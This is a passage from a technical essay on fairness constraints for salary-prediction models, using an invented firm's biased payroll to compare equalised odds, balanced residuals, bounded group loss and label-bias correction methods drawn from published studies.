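| Ogura and Takeda's weights | 21.6 + 2.6 × years | 5.2 | 10.8 |
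| Five strata | 45 | 0 | 29 |
| Pope and Sydnor | 27 + 2 × years | 4 | 9 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 25 + 2 × years, plus 4 for women | 0 | 13 |

### Tainted variables

Žliobaitė and colleagues assume that past discrimination depended directly on the protected attribute and did not work through other variables in the records. This assumption often fails for real personnel files. In pay-discrimination lawsuits, an employer may point out that men and women in the same job grade earn similar amounts. Employees may reply that grade is a "tainted variable", because the employer assigned the grades and may have discriminated in doing so. In the retail chain that Benson and colleagues studied, job level accounted for most of the pay gap, but biased ratings of potential had influenced who reached each level.

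*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019) discusses the general problem, which the legal scholar Ian Ayres calls included-variable bias. Ayres's example is the Griggs case about Duke Power's diploma requirement. A regression that controlled for diplomas would probably have found a smaller racial disparity. But the case was about whether the requirement itself unfairly excluded Black workers, so controlling for diplomas would have hidden the effect in dispute.

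Suppose the firm pays men the standard rate for their grade and women 2 less, and managers place women in grades worth 4 less than their experience merits. Each woman still loses 6 in total, so the payroll is unchanged. If the developer uses grade as the explanatory variable, Pope and Sydnor's method detects only the deduction of 2 and predicts 1 below the grade rate for everyone. Men then get 1 too little and women 5 too little, and the squared error against fair pay rises from 9 to 13. If the grades accounted for the whole 6, men and women in the same grade would earn the same, so there would be nothing for the method to correct, even though the women would have three more years of experience.

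Leaving grade out restores the rule 27 + 2 × years. But women's grades may be lower because their posts carry less responsibility, and they may have ended up in those posts for reasons that nobody considers unfair. In that case only the deduction of 2 is unfair, and a model without grade would suffer from omitted-variable bias, wrongly treating all 6 as discrimination. The firm cannot tell from the payroll which explanation is right, so it would need evidence about the grades themselves, such as how employees performed after managers promoted them or passed them over.

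Ayres suggests a compromise in which the model includes a suspect variable but caps its coefficient at a level the employer can justify. In the firm, capping the group-blind model's value of experience at 2 per year gives 27 + 2 × years. Jung and colleagues note that such caps are hard to determine and defend. Here the firm would have to know that a year of experience is worth 2 and not 2.6.

Their own method first uses all the available information to estimate how justified a decision is for each person, then compares people from different groups who have the same estimate. They applied it to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York, estimating each person's probability of carrying a weapon. Police searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people with the same estimated risk. The disparities were substantially larger than those found by a standard regression that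 controlled for every recorded variable.

The police data included whether a search found a weapon, but the firm has no comparable measure unless it obtains independent valuations of its employees' work. If it used recorded pay instead, every woman's work would seem to be worth 6 less than it is, and the comparison would show no disparity.

A firm with good evidence that its grades are biased could also correct them instead of discarding them. It could estimate how much lower women's grades are than those of men with the same experience, and remove that difference before predicting pay. The corrected grades would still distinguish strong employees from weak ones. But this method assumes that men and women with equal experience deserve the same grades on average, and it requires using each applicant's gender, which may expose the firm to a claim of disparate treatment.

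Experience may also reflect discrimination, if the trade kept women out of the jobs where people gain it. Anyone who therefore considers the gap of 4 unfair too would set fair pay for women at 34 + 2 × years, which makes average fair pay 50 for both groups. Pope and Sydnor's rule would then be 3 too low for men and 7 too low for women, a squared error of 29. The counterfactually fair rule would be 5 too low for everyone, a squared error of 25, but would get every difference between employees right.

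## Constraints on prediction errors

Constraints on prediction errors compare each group's predictions with its recorded outcomes, and require the errors to be small or evenly spread. Unlike equal means and demographic parity, which compare only men's predictions with women's, they let groups have different average predictions, so they can keep the gap of 4 that experience explains in the invented firm. But they measure errors against recorded pay, which is 6 too low for every woman.

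### Cleary's definition of a biased test

The approach began with a study of the SAT, a college admission test, at three racially integrated colleges. In *Test Bias*, Cleary (1966, usually cited in the 1968 journal version) called a test biased for members of a group if, in predicting the outcome it was designed for, "consistent nonzero errors of prediction are made for members of the subgroup". To apply the definition, one fits a single regression line to everybody and checks whether its predictions are systematically too high or too low for one group.

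At the two eastern colleges, the regression lines for Black and white students did not differ significantly. At the third, in the southwest, the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. By this definition, the test was slightly biased in their favour.

In 1971 the psychologist Robert Thorndike pointed out that such definitions presuppose an outcome that is "a perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure" (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018, *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*). The firm's recorded pay is not such a measure. Its common regression line is the group-blind model, 21.6 + 2.6 × years, which predicts 42.4 for women on average, while their recorded pay averages 40. By Cleary's definition, the model is biased in women's favour by 2.4, even though its predictions for them average 3.6 below fair pay.

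Cole explains in *Bias in Selection* that if the groups' regression lines differ, fairness in Cleary's sense requires a separate equation for each group. This is the usual remedy, but in the firm it would make things worse. The equations would be 30 + 2 × years for men and 24 + 2 × years for women, which would restore the underpayment in full.

Something similar may have happened with real employment tests. The National Academies' *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction* reports a check of the General Aptitude Test Battery, a US government test for job seekers, using 72 studies with 6,290 Black and 11,923 non-minority employees. In 70 of the studies, the regression lines for the two groups had similar slopes. In 26 of those 70, the lines differed significantly in height, and the line for Black employees was lower in 25 of them. A single equation for both groups was therefore more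 likely to overpredict Black employees' performance than to underpredict it.

In most of these studies, however, "performance" meant a supervisor's rating. One survey of earlier research found that white supervisors rated the average white employee above 64% of Black employees, while Black supervisors rated the average Black employee above 67% of white ones. Another found that Black and white workers differed about as much on objective measures, such as units produced or absences, as on ratings, so prejudiced ratings probably don't account for the whole difference. The National Academies chapter warns that any interpretation depends on the ratings being free of bias.

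Comparing regression lines nevertheless became the standard check for bias in employment tests. Meade and Tonidandel (2010), in *Not Seeing Clearly With Cleary*, argue that psychologists rely on this comparison too much, that it makes many implicit assumptions, and that a difference between the lines does not by itself show that the test is flawed.

### Balanced residuals

Besides equal means, Calders and colleagues proposed a constraint on residuals, the gaps between recorded and predicted values. Balanced residuals means that the average residual is the same in every group:

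E[Y − f | A = man] = E[Y − f | A = woman].

Cleary's definition requires each group's average error to be zero, whereas this constraint only requires the averages to be equal. Rearranging the equation gives

E[f | A = man] − E[f | A = woman] = E[Y | A = man] − E[Y | A = woman].

The predicted gap must therefore equal the recorded gap, which in the firm is 10.

An ordinary least-squares model that has gender as an input always satisfies this constraint. If its predictions for women were too high on average, lowering them all by the same amount would reduce the error, so the fitting process would already have lowered them. The constraint affects the model only when the developer has left gender out, and it then requires the model to recover the missing difference between men and women from the other inputs.

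Imposing it on the firm's group-blind model widens the predicted gap from 5.2 to 10. Men have only two more years of experience than women on average, so each year must be worth 5, and the rule becomes

predicted pay = 5 × years.

This pay scale matches both groups' average recorded pay but pays individuals unfairly. Someone with five years of experience gets 25 when fair pay is 40, and someone with fourteen years gets 70 when fair pay is 58. With more inputs, a model could satisfy the constraint less crudely by putting more weight on career breaks, part-time hours and other proxies for gender.

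### Limits on each group's error

Errors that average zero can still be large. A model that is 10 too high for half of the women and 10 too low for the other half has a perfectly balanced average. Bounded group loss, which Agarwal and colleagues study alongside demographic parity, limits the size of the errors instead. With squared error, it requires

E[(Y − f)² | A = a] ≤ ζ for every group a,

where ζ is the highest error the developer will accept. The developer can also set a different limit for each group.

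Bounded group loss limits the prediction error for each group so that every group gets adequate service. Speech recognition, for example, should work acceptably for speakers of every accent, even if it works better for some than for others. Requiring equal errors would be a poor way to achieve this, because a developer could comply by making the system worse for the groups it serves well. Agarwal and colleagues show that bounded group loss is equivalent to reducing the worst group's error while keeping overall error low. If no available model can meet the limit for some group, they advise collecting more data on that group or finding more informative inputs.

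### Equalised odds for salaries

Equalised odds, also called separation, requires predictions to have the same distribution for men and women who have the same recorded outcome:

One constraint requires a model's prediction f to have the same distribution for men and women who have the same actual outcome Y. Formally, P(f ≤ t | Y = y, A = man) = P(f ≤ t | Y = y, A = woman) for every t and y, where A is gender.

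For a yes-or-no outcome, this means comparing people who repaid a loan with others who repaid, and people who defaulted with others who defaulted. Both comparisons are easy with enough data. But a salary can take thousands of values, and the data may include only one woman and no man who earns exactly 43,217. Checking the constraint therefore requires estimating how predictions would be distributed at salaries with few or no people to compare.

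One method uses the ratio of the two groups' distributions, which should be 1 everywhere. By Bayes' rule,

P(f | Y, A = 1) / P(f | Y, A = 0) = [P(A = 1 | f, Y) / P(A = 0 | f, Y)] × [P(A = 0 | Y) / P(A = 1 | Y)].

The right-hand side contains only probabilities of belonging to a group, so a developer can train one classifier to estimate gender from recorded pay and another to estimate it from both recorded pay and the regression model's prediction. If adding the prediction doesn't improve the estimate, the regression model satisfies equalised odds.

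The result depends heavily on which classifier one uses. Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, trained 22 models on each of three datasets and ranked them by how close they came to equalised odds. Three closely related classifiers produced almost the same rankings. But the correlation between rankings from ordinary logistic regression and those from a more flexible version was 0.89 for law students' grades, 0.12 for crime rates and −0.4 for medical insurance costs. A developer choosing the fairer of two crime models this way could easily get opposite answers from two reasonable classifiers. A reliable measure matters most when groups are very different, but in tests on 40 artificial datasets, disagreement grew as the groups became more different.

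Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, use a cruder version that is easier to check. They divide the outcomes into ranges and require similar average predictions for both groups within each range. The spread of predictions can still differ between the groups, and wide ranges put people with quite different outcomes together.

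In the firm, equalised odds wrongly compares men and women who have the same recorded pay but different experience. At a recorded pay of 45, a man has seven and a half years of experience and a woman has ten and a half, because the firm underpays her. The fair rule predicts 45 for him and 51 for her, which violates the constraint. The group-blind model also violates it, predicting 41.1 and 48.9. To satisfy the constraint, a rule that uses only experience would have to predict the same salary for any two people whose experience differs by three years. If predicted pay may not fall as experience rises, everyone must then get the same prediction.

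### Penalties on similar pairs

Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, also compare people with similar recorded outcomes, but they avoid estimating whole distributions. They form every possible pair of one person from each group and give the pair a weight, d(yᵢ, yⱼ), which shrinks as the two recorded outcomes get further apart. Training then minimises the usual error plus a multiple of one of two penalties:

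individual penalty = average of d(yᵢ, yⱼ) × (f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))²,
group penalty = (average of d(yᵢ, yⱼ) × (f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)))².

Suppose the model's prediction for a man is 3 higher than for a woman with the same recorded pay, and in another such pair it is 3 lower. These differences cancel in the group penalty, but the individual penalty squares them before adding them, so both pairs increase it.

To compare datasets, Berk and colleagues define the price of fairness as the lowest error a model can achieve while reducing the penalty to a fraction α of its original value, divided by the lowest error it can achieve when the penalty is not applied. A value of 1.2 means that error rises by 20%.

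Berk and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy on six datasets. Two had numerical outcomes (crime rates and prison sentences), and four had yes-or-no outcomes (income above $50,000, reoffending, credit-card default and passing the bar exam). The loss stayed low for sentences and reoffending but rose steadily for crime rates and the bar exam. Sometimes it also depended on whether both groups shared one model. On the bar exam data, the group penalty reduced accuracy much more with a shared model than with separate ones, while on the income data the individual penalty reduced it less with a shared model. Berk and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy differs too much between datasets to support general rules.

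The penalties rest on the stated assumption that the recorded outcome is the ground truth about a person's merit. This is hard to accept for the prison data, where the outcome is the sentence a judge chose. If judges gave men longer sentences than women for the same crime, the penalties would compare a man with a woman whose crime was more serious, and would push the model to predict the same sentence for both.

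Eliminating the penalties could make the firm's predictions much less accurate without bringing them closer to fair pay. Suppose only pairs with equal recorded pay count. The woman in each pair has three more years of experience than the man, so the group-blind model can eliminate either penalty only by ignoring experience and predicting 45 for everyone. Its squared error against the payroll then rises from 7.2 to 41, a factor of about 5.7, and its error against fair pay rises from 10.8 to 29.

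### Why a biased model can pass

A model that reproduces the records exactly makes no errors, so it satisfies any constraint on errors, however unfair the records are. The firm's model with gender as an input reproduces them exactly, so it satisfies balanced residuals, equalised odds and, even with a limit of zero, bounded group loss. It still deducts 6 from every woman's pay. Berk and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own penalties, which are small for any perfectly accurate model and so might seem to be an unusual measure of accuracy rather than fairness.

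The same constraints can rule out fair predictions. If a model predicted Y* for everyone, its average residual in each group would be the average of Y − Y*, which label bias makes differ between groups. Perfectly fair predictions therefore satisfy balanced residuals only if the records have no label bias.

The table compares four models. Residuals are recorded pay minus predicted pay.

| Model | Predicted gap | Average residual, men | Average residual, women | Squared error against payroll, men | Squared error against payroll, women | Squared error against fair pay, all staff |
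|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience and gender | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Experience only | 5.2 | 2.4 | −2.4 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| Experience only, balanced residuals | 10 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 36 | 54 |
| Fair pay | 4 | 0 | −6 | 0 | 36 | 0 |

A model that predicts fair pay fails bounded group loss at any limit below 36, because its prediction for every woman is 6 above her salary in the payroll. The group-blind model fails only at limits below 7.2. A developer who then followed the advice to find more informative inputs would bring the bias back. If job titles, part-time hours and career breaks revealed enough about gender to produce a predicted pay gap of 5.4, compared with 6 in the payroll, adding them would cut the squared error against the payroll from 7.2 to 0.9.

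### A model meant to find underpaid staff

Troxell and colleagues imagine a company that uses a neural network to predict each employee's hourly wage. If someone earns much less than the model predicts, the company alerts management that the person may deserve a raise. Troxell and colleagues add a final step to the network, called a fairness layer, which replaces its predictions with the closest set that satisfies a chosen constraint. The layer is part of the network during training, so the rest of the model can adapt to it.

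In this experiment, the constraint requires each group's average prediction to almost exactly equal its average recorded wage. The staff are split into two groups in five ways, by gender, age, marital status, managerial status and whether they have a technical degree, and the constraint applies to both groups in each split, which makes ten conditions. It is slightly stricter than balanced residuals, because every group's average residual must be practically zero. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, the psychologist Marshall Jones described the same condition in 1973 and called it "mean-fair".

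The argument is especially strong here because the company uses the residuals to find underpaid people. If the company underpays women as a group, the constraint sets women's average residual to zero, which hides the underpayment from management.

In the firm, the unconstrained group-blind model would be quite good at identifying underpaid employees. If experience follows a bell curve, about 98% of women earn less than it predicts, compared with about 2% of men. Under the constraint, the rule becomes 5 × years, and half of the women and half of the men earn less than predicted. The model then flags employees with more experience than their group's average, including many men whose pay is already fair. The model that has gender as an input satisfies the constraint without adjustment and flags nobody as underpaid.

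Troxell and colleagues tested the method on records of 1,200 employees. It satisfied all ten conditions with a mean squared error of 0.0834 on a standardised scale, against 0.0827 for a model whose penalty was so weak that it met only one. The small difference isn't surprising, since the conditions only require the model to match the wages it was already trained to predict. They also compared the method with correcting an unconstrained model afterwards, which was almost as accurate but lowered the predicted wages of 319 people. Neither comparison measures whether the employees with large negative residuals were really underpaid, and the records contain no independent measure of what anyone's work was worth.

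The constraint is more reasonable for some of the other groups. Managers usually earn more because their jobs carry more responsibility, and a model that failed to capture this would wrongly make other staff look underpaid. Matching the recorded averages for managers and non-managers prevents that. The method can still find a woman who earns less than similar women. But it can't find underpayment that affects women in general, so a company looking for that should leave gender out of the constraint.

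### When the record can be trusted

Error constraints suit a different problem, in which the recorded outcomes are right but the model predicts them badly for one group. Suppose the firm wants to predict output, which it counts accurately, and men are 90% of the staff. Men produce 50 units on average and women 40 because the firm assigned them to different machines, but the model has no information about machines. Least squares predicts 49 for everyone. The squared difference between this prediction and the group's average output is 1 for men and 81 for women, but averaged over all staff it is only 9.

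Bounded group loss reveals the problem. With a limit of 36, the model must predict 46, which lowers the women's error to 36 and raises the men's to 16. A better response is to find out why the limit is hard to meet and record which machine each person uses, so that the model can predict both groups' output well. Agarwal and colleagues recommend using the constraint as a diagnostic in this way.

Poor accuracy for a smaller group can seriously harm its members even when the average error is zero. Cole gives an example with 100 minority and 400 majority applicants for 100 places. The minority's regression line is lower and flatter, so even minority applicants with high test scores get modest predictions. If the institution accepts the applicants with the highest predicted performance, it accepts nobody from the minority, although about 16% of minority applicants could succeed. Each group's equation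 is correct on average, so the predictions satisfy Cleary's definition.

A limit on squared error may miss this too. In the 72 studies of the government's aptitude test, the average correlation between test scores and performance was 0.19 for non-minority employees and 0.12 for Black employees. But the typical prediction error was larger for Black employees in 40 of the studies and smaller in the other 32. When correlations are this low, the size of the error depends mainly on how much the performance ratings vary, so a developer should also check how well the model distinguishes people within each group.

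Even the firm's payroll is reliable for some purposes, such as forecasting the wage bill. The group-blind model would overestimate the cost of a department of 100 women with average experience by 240,000. This forecast should have balanced residuals, and including gender in the model is the simplest way to achieve that, since nobody's pay depends on the result.

The same kind of comparison can reveal bias instead of preserving it when the outcome variable is better chosen. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the hospital model by using essentially Cleary's test, but with health instead of cost as the outcome.

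## Whether constraints bring predictions closer to fair outcomes

The comparisons so far relied on a stated rule for fair pay. A real employer has only its records, and the same records fit quite different accounts of what was fair. The invented firm's payroll shows that a woman earns 6 less than a man with the same experience, and that women have two years less experience on average. At least three accounts fit it:

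- Nothing is unfair. For example, the men work nights, night work is worth 6 more, and the file doesn't record shifts. Fair pay equals recorded pay.
- The deduction of 6 is unfair but the experience gap is legitimate. Fair pay is 30 + 2 × years for everyone.
- The deduction is unfair, and so is the experience gap, because the trade kept women out of the jobs where people gain experience. Women's fair pay is 34 + 2 × years.

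The payroll would be identical in each case, so a statistical procedure that uses only the payroll must produce the same result, even though fair pay differs between the cases.

Average fair pay is 45, 48 or 50, depending on the account. Every model's predictions average 45 because actual pay does, and none of the constraints raises that average to 48 or 50. The table therefore adds the missing 3 or 5 to every prediction, so the squared errors measure only how well each model predicts differences in fair pay between people.

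| Model | Nothing unfair | Deduction unfair | Deduction and experience gap unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience and gender, no constraint | 0 | 9 | 25 |
| Group-blind | 7.2 | 1.8 | 8.2 |
| Pope and Sydnor | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Demographic parity | 25 | 4 | 0 |

A different model is best under each account. Deleting gender is never best, but its worst result is 8.2, slightly better than the worst result for Pope and Sydnor's model (9) and much better than for the other two models (25). An employer who can't decide between the accounts might prefer the group-blind model for that reason, but its advantage depends on experience being a weak proxy for gender. With more proxies among the inputs, it would behave more like the unconstrained model.

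Some people will think only part of the experience gap is unfair. If that part is less than half, Pope and Sydnor's method comes closer to fair pay than demographic parity does. The group-blind model comes closer than demographic parity only if the unfair part is less than about a fifth.

### Two assumptions about merit

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler et al., 2016) distinguishes the "construct space", which holds the qualities a decision-maker cares about, from the "observed space", which holds what the data record. Nobody can observe the construct space, so any claim that a data-driven decision is fair depends on an assumption about how the two spaces are related.

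One such assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that distances between people are nearly the same in both spaces. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of treating loan default as a good approximation of creditworthiness. The opposing assumption, "we are all equal", is that the groups do not really differ, so a large difference between them in the data must come from how the data arose.

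*Fairness in Ranking* (2021) describes these as two extreme cases. For the firm, they correspond to the outer columns of the table. If the payroll reflects merit, there is nothing to correct. If men and women are equal in merit, fair pay has the same distribution in both groups, and demographic parity gets every pay difference between employees right. The middle column fits neither assumption, because its payroll is distorted but the work men currently do is also worth more on average.

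"Equal in merit" is also ambiguous. Someone can believe that men and women have equal potential but that pay should follow the work they do now. On that view, equal potential does not justify equal average pay. An employer who adopts demographic parity because "we are all equal" needs to explain in what respect people are equal and why pay should depend on it.

### Proofs that a constraint can recover the best rule

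In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) prove that, under some assumptions, the equal opportunity constraint undoes the bias in training data for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to hire someone. This constraint requires the model to accept the same share of each group's positively labelled members. The proof assumes that, in the true data, the best possible rule accepts the same fraction of each group and makes errors at the same rate in each. Bias enters the training data when qualified members of the disadvantaged group are missing or are labelled as unqualified.

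Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and 80% of the people the best rule accepts are qualified. Prejudiced managers then label half of the qualified women as unqualified. Only 40% of the women the best rule accepts now have positive labels, so an unconstrained model matches the labels more often by rejecting all these women.

Under equal opportunity, the model can reject these women only if it also rejects the corresponding men, 80% of whom have positive labels. Accepting both groups matches 80% of the men's labels and 40% of the women's, while rejecting both matches 20% and 60%. The model therefore accepts both, as it would with unbiased labels. In this example, the unconstrained model rejects the women once managers mislabel more than 37.5% of those who are qualified, but the constrained model accepts them until that share reaches 75%.

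Blum and Stangl proved that certain conditions are enough for recovery, and Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, proved that the same conditions are also necessary. Let r be the disadvantaged group's share of the population, δ the best rule's error rate, and ν the share of qualified members whom someone mislabels. Let βₚ and βₙ be the shares of the group's qualified and unqualified members who remain in the data. The conditions are

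(1 − r)(1 − 2δ) + r[(1 − δ)βₚ(1 − 2ν) − δβₙ] > 0,
(1 − r)(1 − 2δ) + r[(1 − δ)βₙ − δβₚ(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

In each line, the first term is the evidence from the advantaged group's correct labels, and the second is from the disadvantaged group's distorted labels. The first line ensures the model still accepts the people it should, and the second ensures it still rejects the people it should. Sharma and Deshpande also extended the result to error rates that vary between people and any type of model whose most accurate version is fair and sufficiently robust.

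Equal opportunity works here because the managers mislabel qualified women at random. The women who keep their positive labels are then a random sample of all qualified women, so the best rule satisfies the constraint in both the biased records and the true data. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) found the same when it added labelling errors to FICO credit data. The errors did not change which cut-offs accept equal shares of each group's qualified applicants, but did change which accept equal shares of the unqualified. Rules that satisfied demographic parity on the biased data also satisfied it on the original data because demographic parity ignores the labels, but this does not show that they were the right rules.

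Blum and Stangl found demographic parity less reliable than equal opportunity for recovering the best rule. If qualified women are missing from the records, the best rule may accept a smaller share of the recorded women than of the recorded men, which violates demographic parity.

Both papers assume that the same share of each group is truly qualified, which is a version of "we are all equal". Blum and Stangl acknowledge that this assumption may be unrealistic in some settings. They defend it for others, such as crimes that both groups commit at similar rates but for which police arrest one group far more often.

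Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, start from the people who assign the labels. They assume that these people try to be accurate but are biased, so that the recorded labels are as close as possible to the true ones given a certain amount of bias. (They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.) It follows that

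true probability of label y ∝ recorded probability of label y × exp(λ·c(x, y)),

where c is the fairness condition written as a function of a person's inputs and label, and λ measures the amount of bias. Giving each record the corresponding weight makes training on the biased labels equivalent to training on the true ones, though for a slightly different mix of people.

Since λ is unknown, the algorithm searches for it. If the model accepts too few women, the algorithm raises the weights of women with positive labels, lowers those of women with negative labels, trains the model again and repeats. Jiang and Nachum point out that this approach has a legal advantage because it does not alter anyone's label, and a court might regard training on altered labels as training on falsified data. But the proof assumes that the true labels satisfy the chosen fairness condition. If they don't, the algorithm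 will remove real differences as well as false ones.

### What carries over to salaries

These theorems concern yes-or-no decisions, which can stay correct despite a lot of distortion, as long as it doesn't push a case across the decision threshold. In salary prediction, however, any bias in the records changes the predicted number.

Equal opportunity does not transfer well to salary prediction either, because men and women with the same recorded pay are not comparable in the firm. Its nearest equivalent for salaries is equalised odds, which the biased model satisfies and the fair model violates.

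Reweighting also works poorly for salaries. Every woman with ten years of experience earns exactly 44, so no set of weights can make a model with access to gender predict anything else for these women. If salaries also varied at random, reweighting would have to give extra weight to the few women who happened to earn several thousand more than others with the same experience.

A simpler result holds for regression. Suppose that bias adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each group, that the groups' average fair outcomes are equal, and that the model may use the protected attribute. The best unconstrained prediction is then the best prediction of the fair outcome plus the group's fixed amount. Requiring equal means removes the difference between those amounts, so the differences between people's predictions are correct, though all the predictions may be too high or too low by the same amount.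 Demographic parity has an error of 0 in the last column of the table because it gives the same predictions as equal means in the firm.

Pope and Sydnor's method gives the same guarantee but assumes instead that fair outcomes do not depend on the protected attribute once the other inputs are known. When the bias has a fixed size, the choice between the two methods depends on which assumption one accepts.

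The guarantee is weaker if the bias is not a fixed amount. When the underpayment grows with experience, predictions under demographic parity still undervalue experience, even if the groups' fair outcomes have the same distribution. The predictions do rank all employees correctly in that case, because the underpayment does not change any woman's rank among women.

### Experiments with known bias

In the theorems, managers mislabel people at random, whereas real prejudice follows stereotypes. Lenders and Toon Calders collected more realistic biased labels in an experiment described in *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024). Each participant saw eight student profiles, ranked them and predicted their grades. Some participants first saw examples or statistics suggesting that boys do worse at school. Adriaensen and colleagues later used the exam dataset containing these labels.

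Lenders turned the rankings into pass or fail labels, which wrongly failed 30% of the boys who had passed and 15% of the girls who had passed. Of the 272 students who studied for less than two hours, the labels wrongly failed 94, and about two thirds of this group were boys. Gender was not the only influence, so adding the same amount to every boy's score would not undo a bias like this.

Lenders then trained models on the biased labels with four fairness methods and tested them on the actual results. Two of the methods narrowed the gap between boys' and girls' predicted pass rates, but the models trained with them predicted the actual results less accurately than a model with no fairness method. One was "massaging", which changes the labels of borderline cases until both groups have the same pass rate. The other was closely related to the method that Agarwal and colleagues use for regression.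 Lenders calls this "window dressing" because the models predicted that more boys would pass, but not necessarily the boys who deserved to. When she tested the same models on the biased labels, both methods looked effective.

Situation testing, which looks for individuals who received worse labels than similar members of the other group, did better, especially when combined with logistic regression. However, the dataset has only 856 records, and its exam results are assumed to be fair even though only some families could afford private lessons. Legast and colleagues, whose own experiments are described below, report that *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) also found that some methods do well on this dataset's biased labels but worse on its fair ones.

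Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, observes that attempts to remove unfairness often ignore which type of bias the data contain. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, tested how much the type matters. They took student records in which men and women had nearly the same pass rate, treated them as fair, and added bias of known types and sizes. To create label bias, they subtracted a penalty from one gender's scores, much like the firm's deduction of 6. They also added random noise, then converted the scores to pass or fail. They trained models on the biased data and tested eight fairness methods on both the biased and the original data.

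On records of 7,040 students from one Open University course, the methods that did best on the fair data looked poor on the data with label bias. One of these methods changes the model's least certain predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group until acceptance rates are equal. Deleting gender and massaging looked good on the biased data but lost a great deal of accuracy on the fair data.

The results were different when the labels were correct but the sample was unrepresentative. In one test, Legast and colleagues removed successful members of one group and unsuccessful members of the other, which exaggerated the gap in success rates. Methods that equalised acceptance rates by changing labels or predictions overcorrected, making outcomes unfair to the other group. Giving records different weights worked well because it roughly reversed the effect of the removals.

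Legast and colleagues conclude that there is no trade-off between fairness and accuracy measured on fair data, since several methods improved both. The conclusion is convincing for their datasets, but they chose ones in which the groups' true outcomes were almost equal. If true outcomes differ, as in the middle column of the firm's table, full demographic parity introduces a new error.

*Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of wrong labels and missing people. On the Adult census data, a model trained on the original records correctly identified a larger share of high-earning men than of high-earning women, with a gap of 8 percentage points. Removing 80% of the women from the training data widened the gap to only 9 points. Relabelling 20% of the high-earning women as low earners widened it to 21 points, and relabelling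 all of them widened it to 55.

Label bias did less harm where the other inputs revealed little about group membership. In a dataset on employment, a model given a random white person and a random member of another group could tell which was which 68% of the time, compared with 93% for men and women in the Adult dataset. Relabelling every employed person in the minority group raised the difference in the employment dataset only from 5 to 9 points.

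With 20% of the labels wrong, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data reduced the difference between the groups in six of eight comparisons. Most of these reductions were well within the variation between repeated runs, so they are weak evidence for doing this in general. In the firm, this would mean predicting everyone's pay as if they were men, which would be right if the women's deduction was the only unfair part. Ceccon and colleagues also used the original records as their standard, so their figures measure how models absorb added bias, not how far the predictions were from fair outcomes.

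Lending offers a rare chance to observe true outcomes, because a lender can approve every applicant and see who repays. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (2022) used data from a lending platform that did this for a month. The researchers modelled the platform's approval decisions, then simulated removing two kinds of gender bias, one from preferences and one from beliefs, rather than imposing equal approval rates. Removing either kind increased expected profit and narrowed the gap between the shares of creditworthy men and women whom the platform approved.

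Most lenders will not approve every applicant, so researchers simulate the missing repayment data. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) generated both true repayment probabilities and repayment records distorted by past discrimination, to test models against the truth. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues, 2025) simulated individual loan applicants from two groups and controlled how much bias entered the process. The researcher Lenders warns that developers of a fairness method may build their own assumptions about discrimination into such data, which makes the method look better than it is.

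### Apparent losses of accuracy

When a paper reports that a constraint reduced accuracy, it usually means accuracy in predicting the records. Berk and colleagues' price of fairness is one such measure. Let f₀ be the best unconstrained prediction of the recorded outcome and f the constrained one. The change in squared error against the fair outcome is

E[(f − f₀)²] − 2E[(f − f₀)(Y* − f₀)].

The first term is the apparent loss, which a developer can calculate from the records. The second depends on whether the constraint moves predictions towards fair outcomes, and nobody can calculate it without knowing Y*.

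Demographic parity has an apparent loss of 25 in the firm, whichever account of the payroll is true. If nothing was unfair, the loss is real. If only the deduction was unfair, the second term is 30, so the error against fair pay falls by 5. If the experience gap was also unfair, the second term is 50 and the error falls by 25.

A large apparent loss is therefore not evidence against a constraint, nor is a small one evidence in its favour.

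### Correcting the outcome instead

A better measure of the outcome can make a constraint unnecessary. Obermeyer and colleagues removed most of the bias they had found in the hospital model by changing what it predicted. Isley and colleagues could detect the bias in their admissions models only because they had the original scores.

Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020), in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, propose a method for cases in which every available measure is imperfect. They treat the true outcome as a hidden variable that influences several recorded ones. For a measure Yⱼ, such a model might be

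Yⱼ = cⱼ + lⱼY* + dⱼA + random error,

where lⱼ is how strongly the measure responds to the true outcome and dⱼ is its bias for or against a group. The inputs predict Y*, and Y* in turn explains the measures. The method works for regression as well as classification.

Boeschoten and colleagues tried this on the health data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. They first trained a model to predict costs alone, with race as an input, and then made predictions as if all patients were the same race. This only slightly reduced the racial difference in chronic illness among patients with equal scores. They then modelled health as the hidden cause of several measures, including costs and chronic conditions, and the difference became much smaller.

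The model relies on strong assumptions, including that relationships are linear and errors follow a bell curve. More importantly, it assumes that the measures are unrelated once the true outcome is known, apart from any group bias the model allows for. If the same manager sets an employee's pay and writes the appraisal, a personal dislike will affect both, and the model will wrongly treat the agreement between pay and appraisal as evidence about the employee's work.

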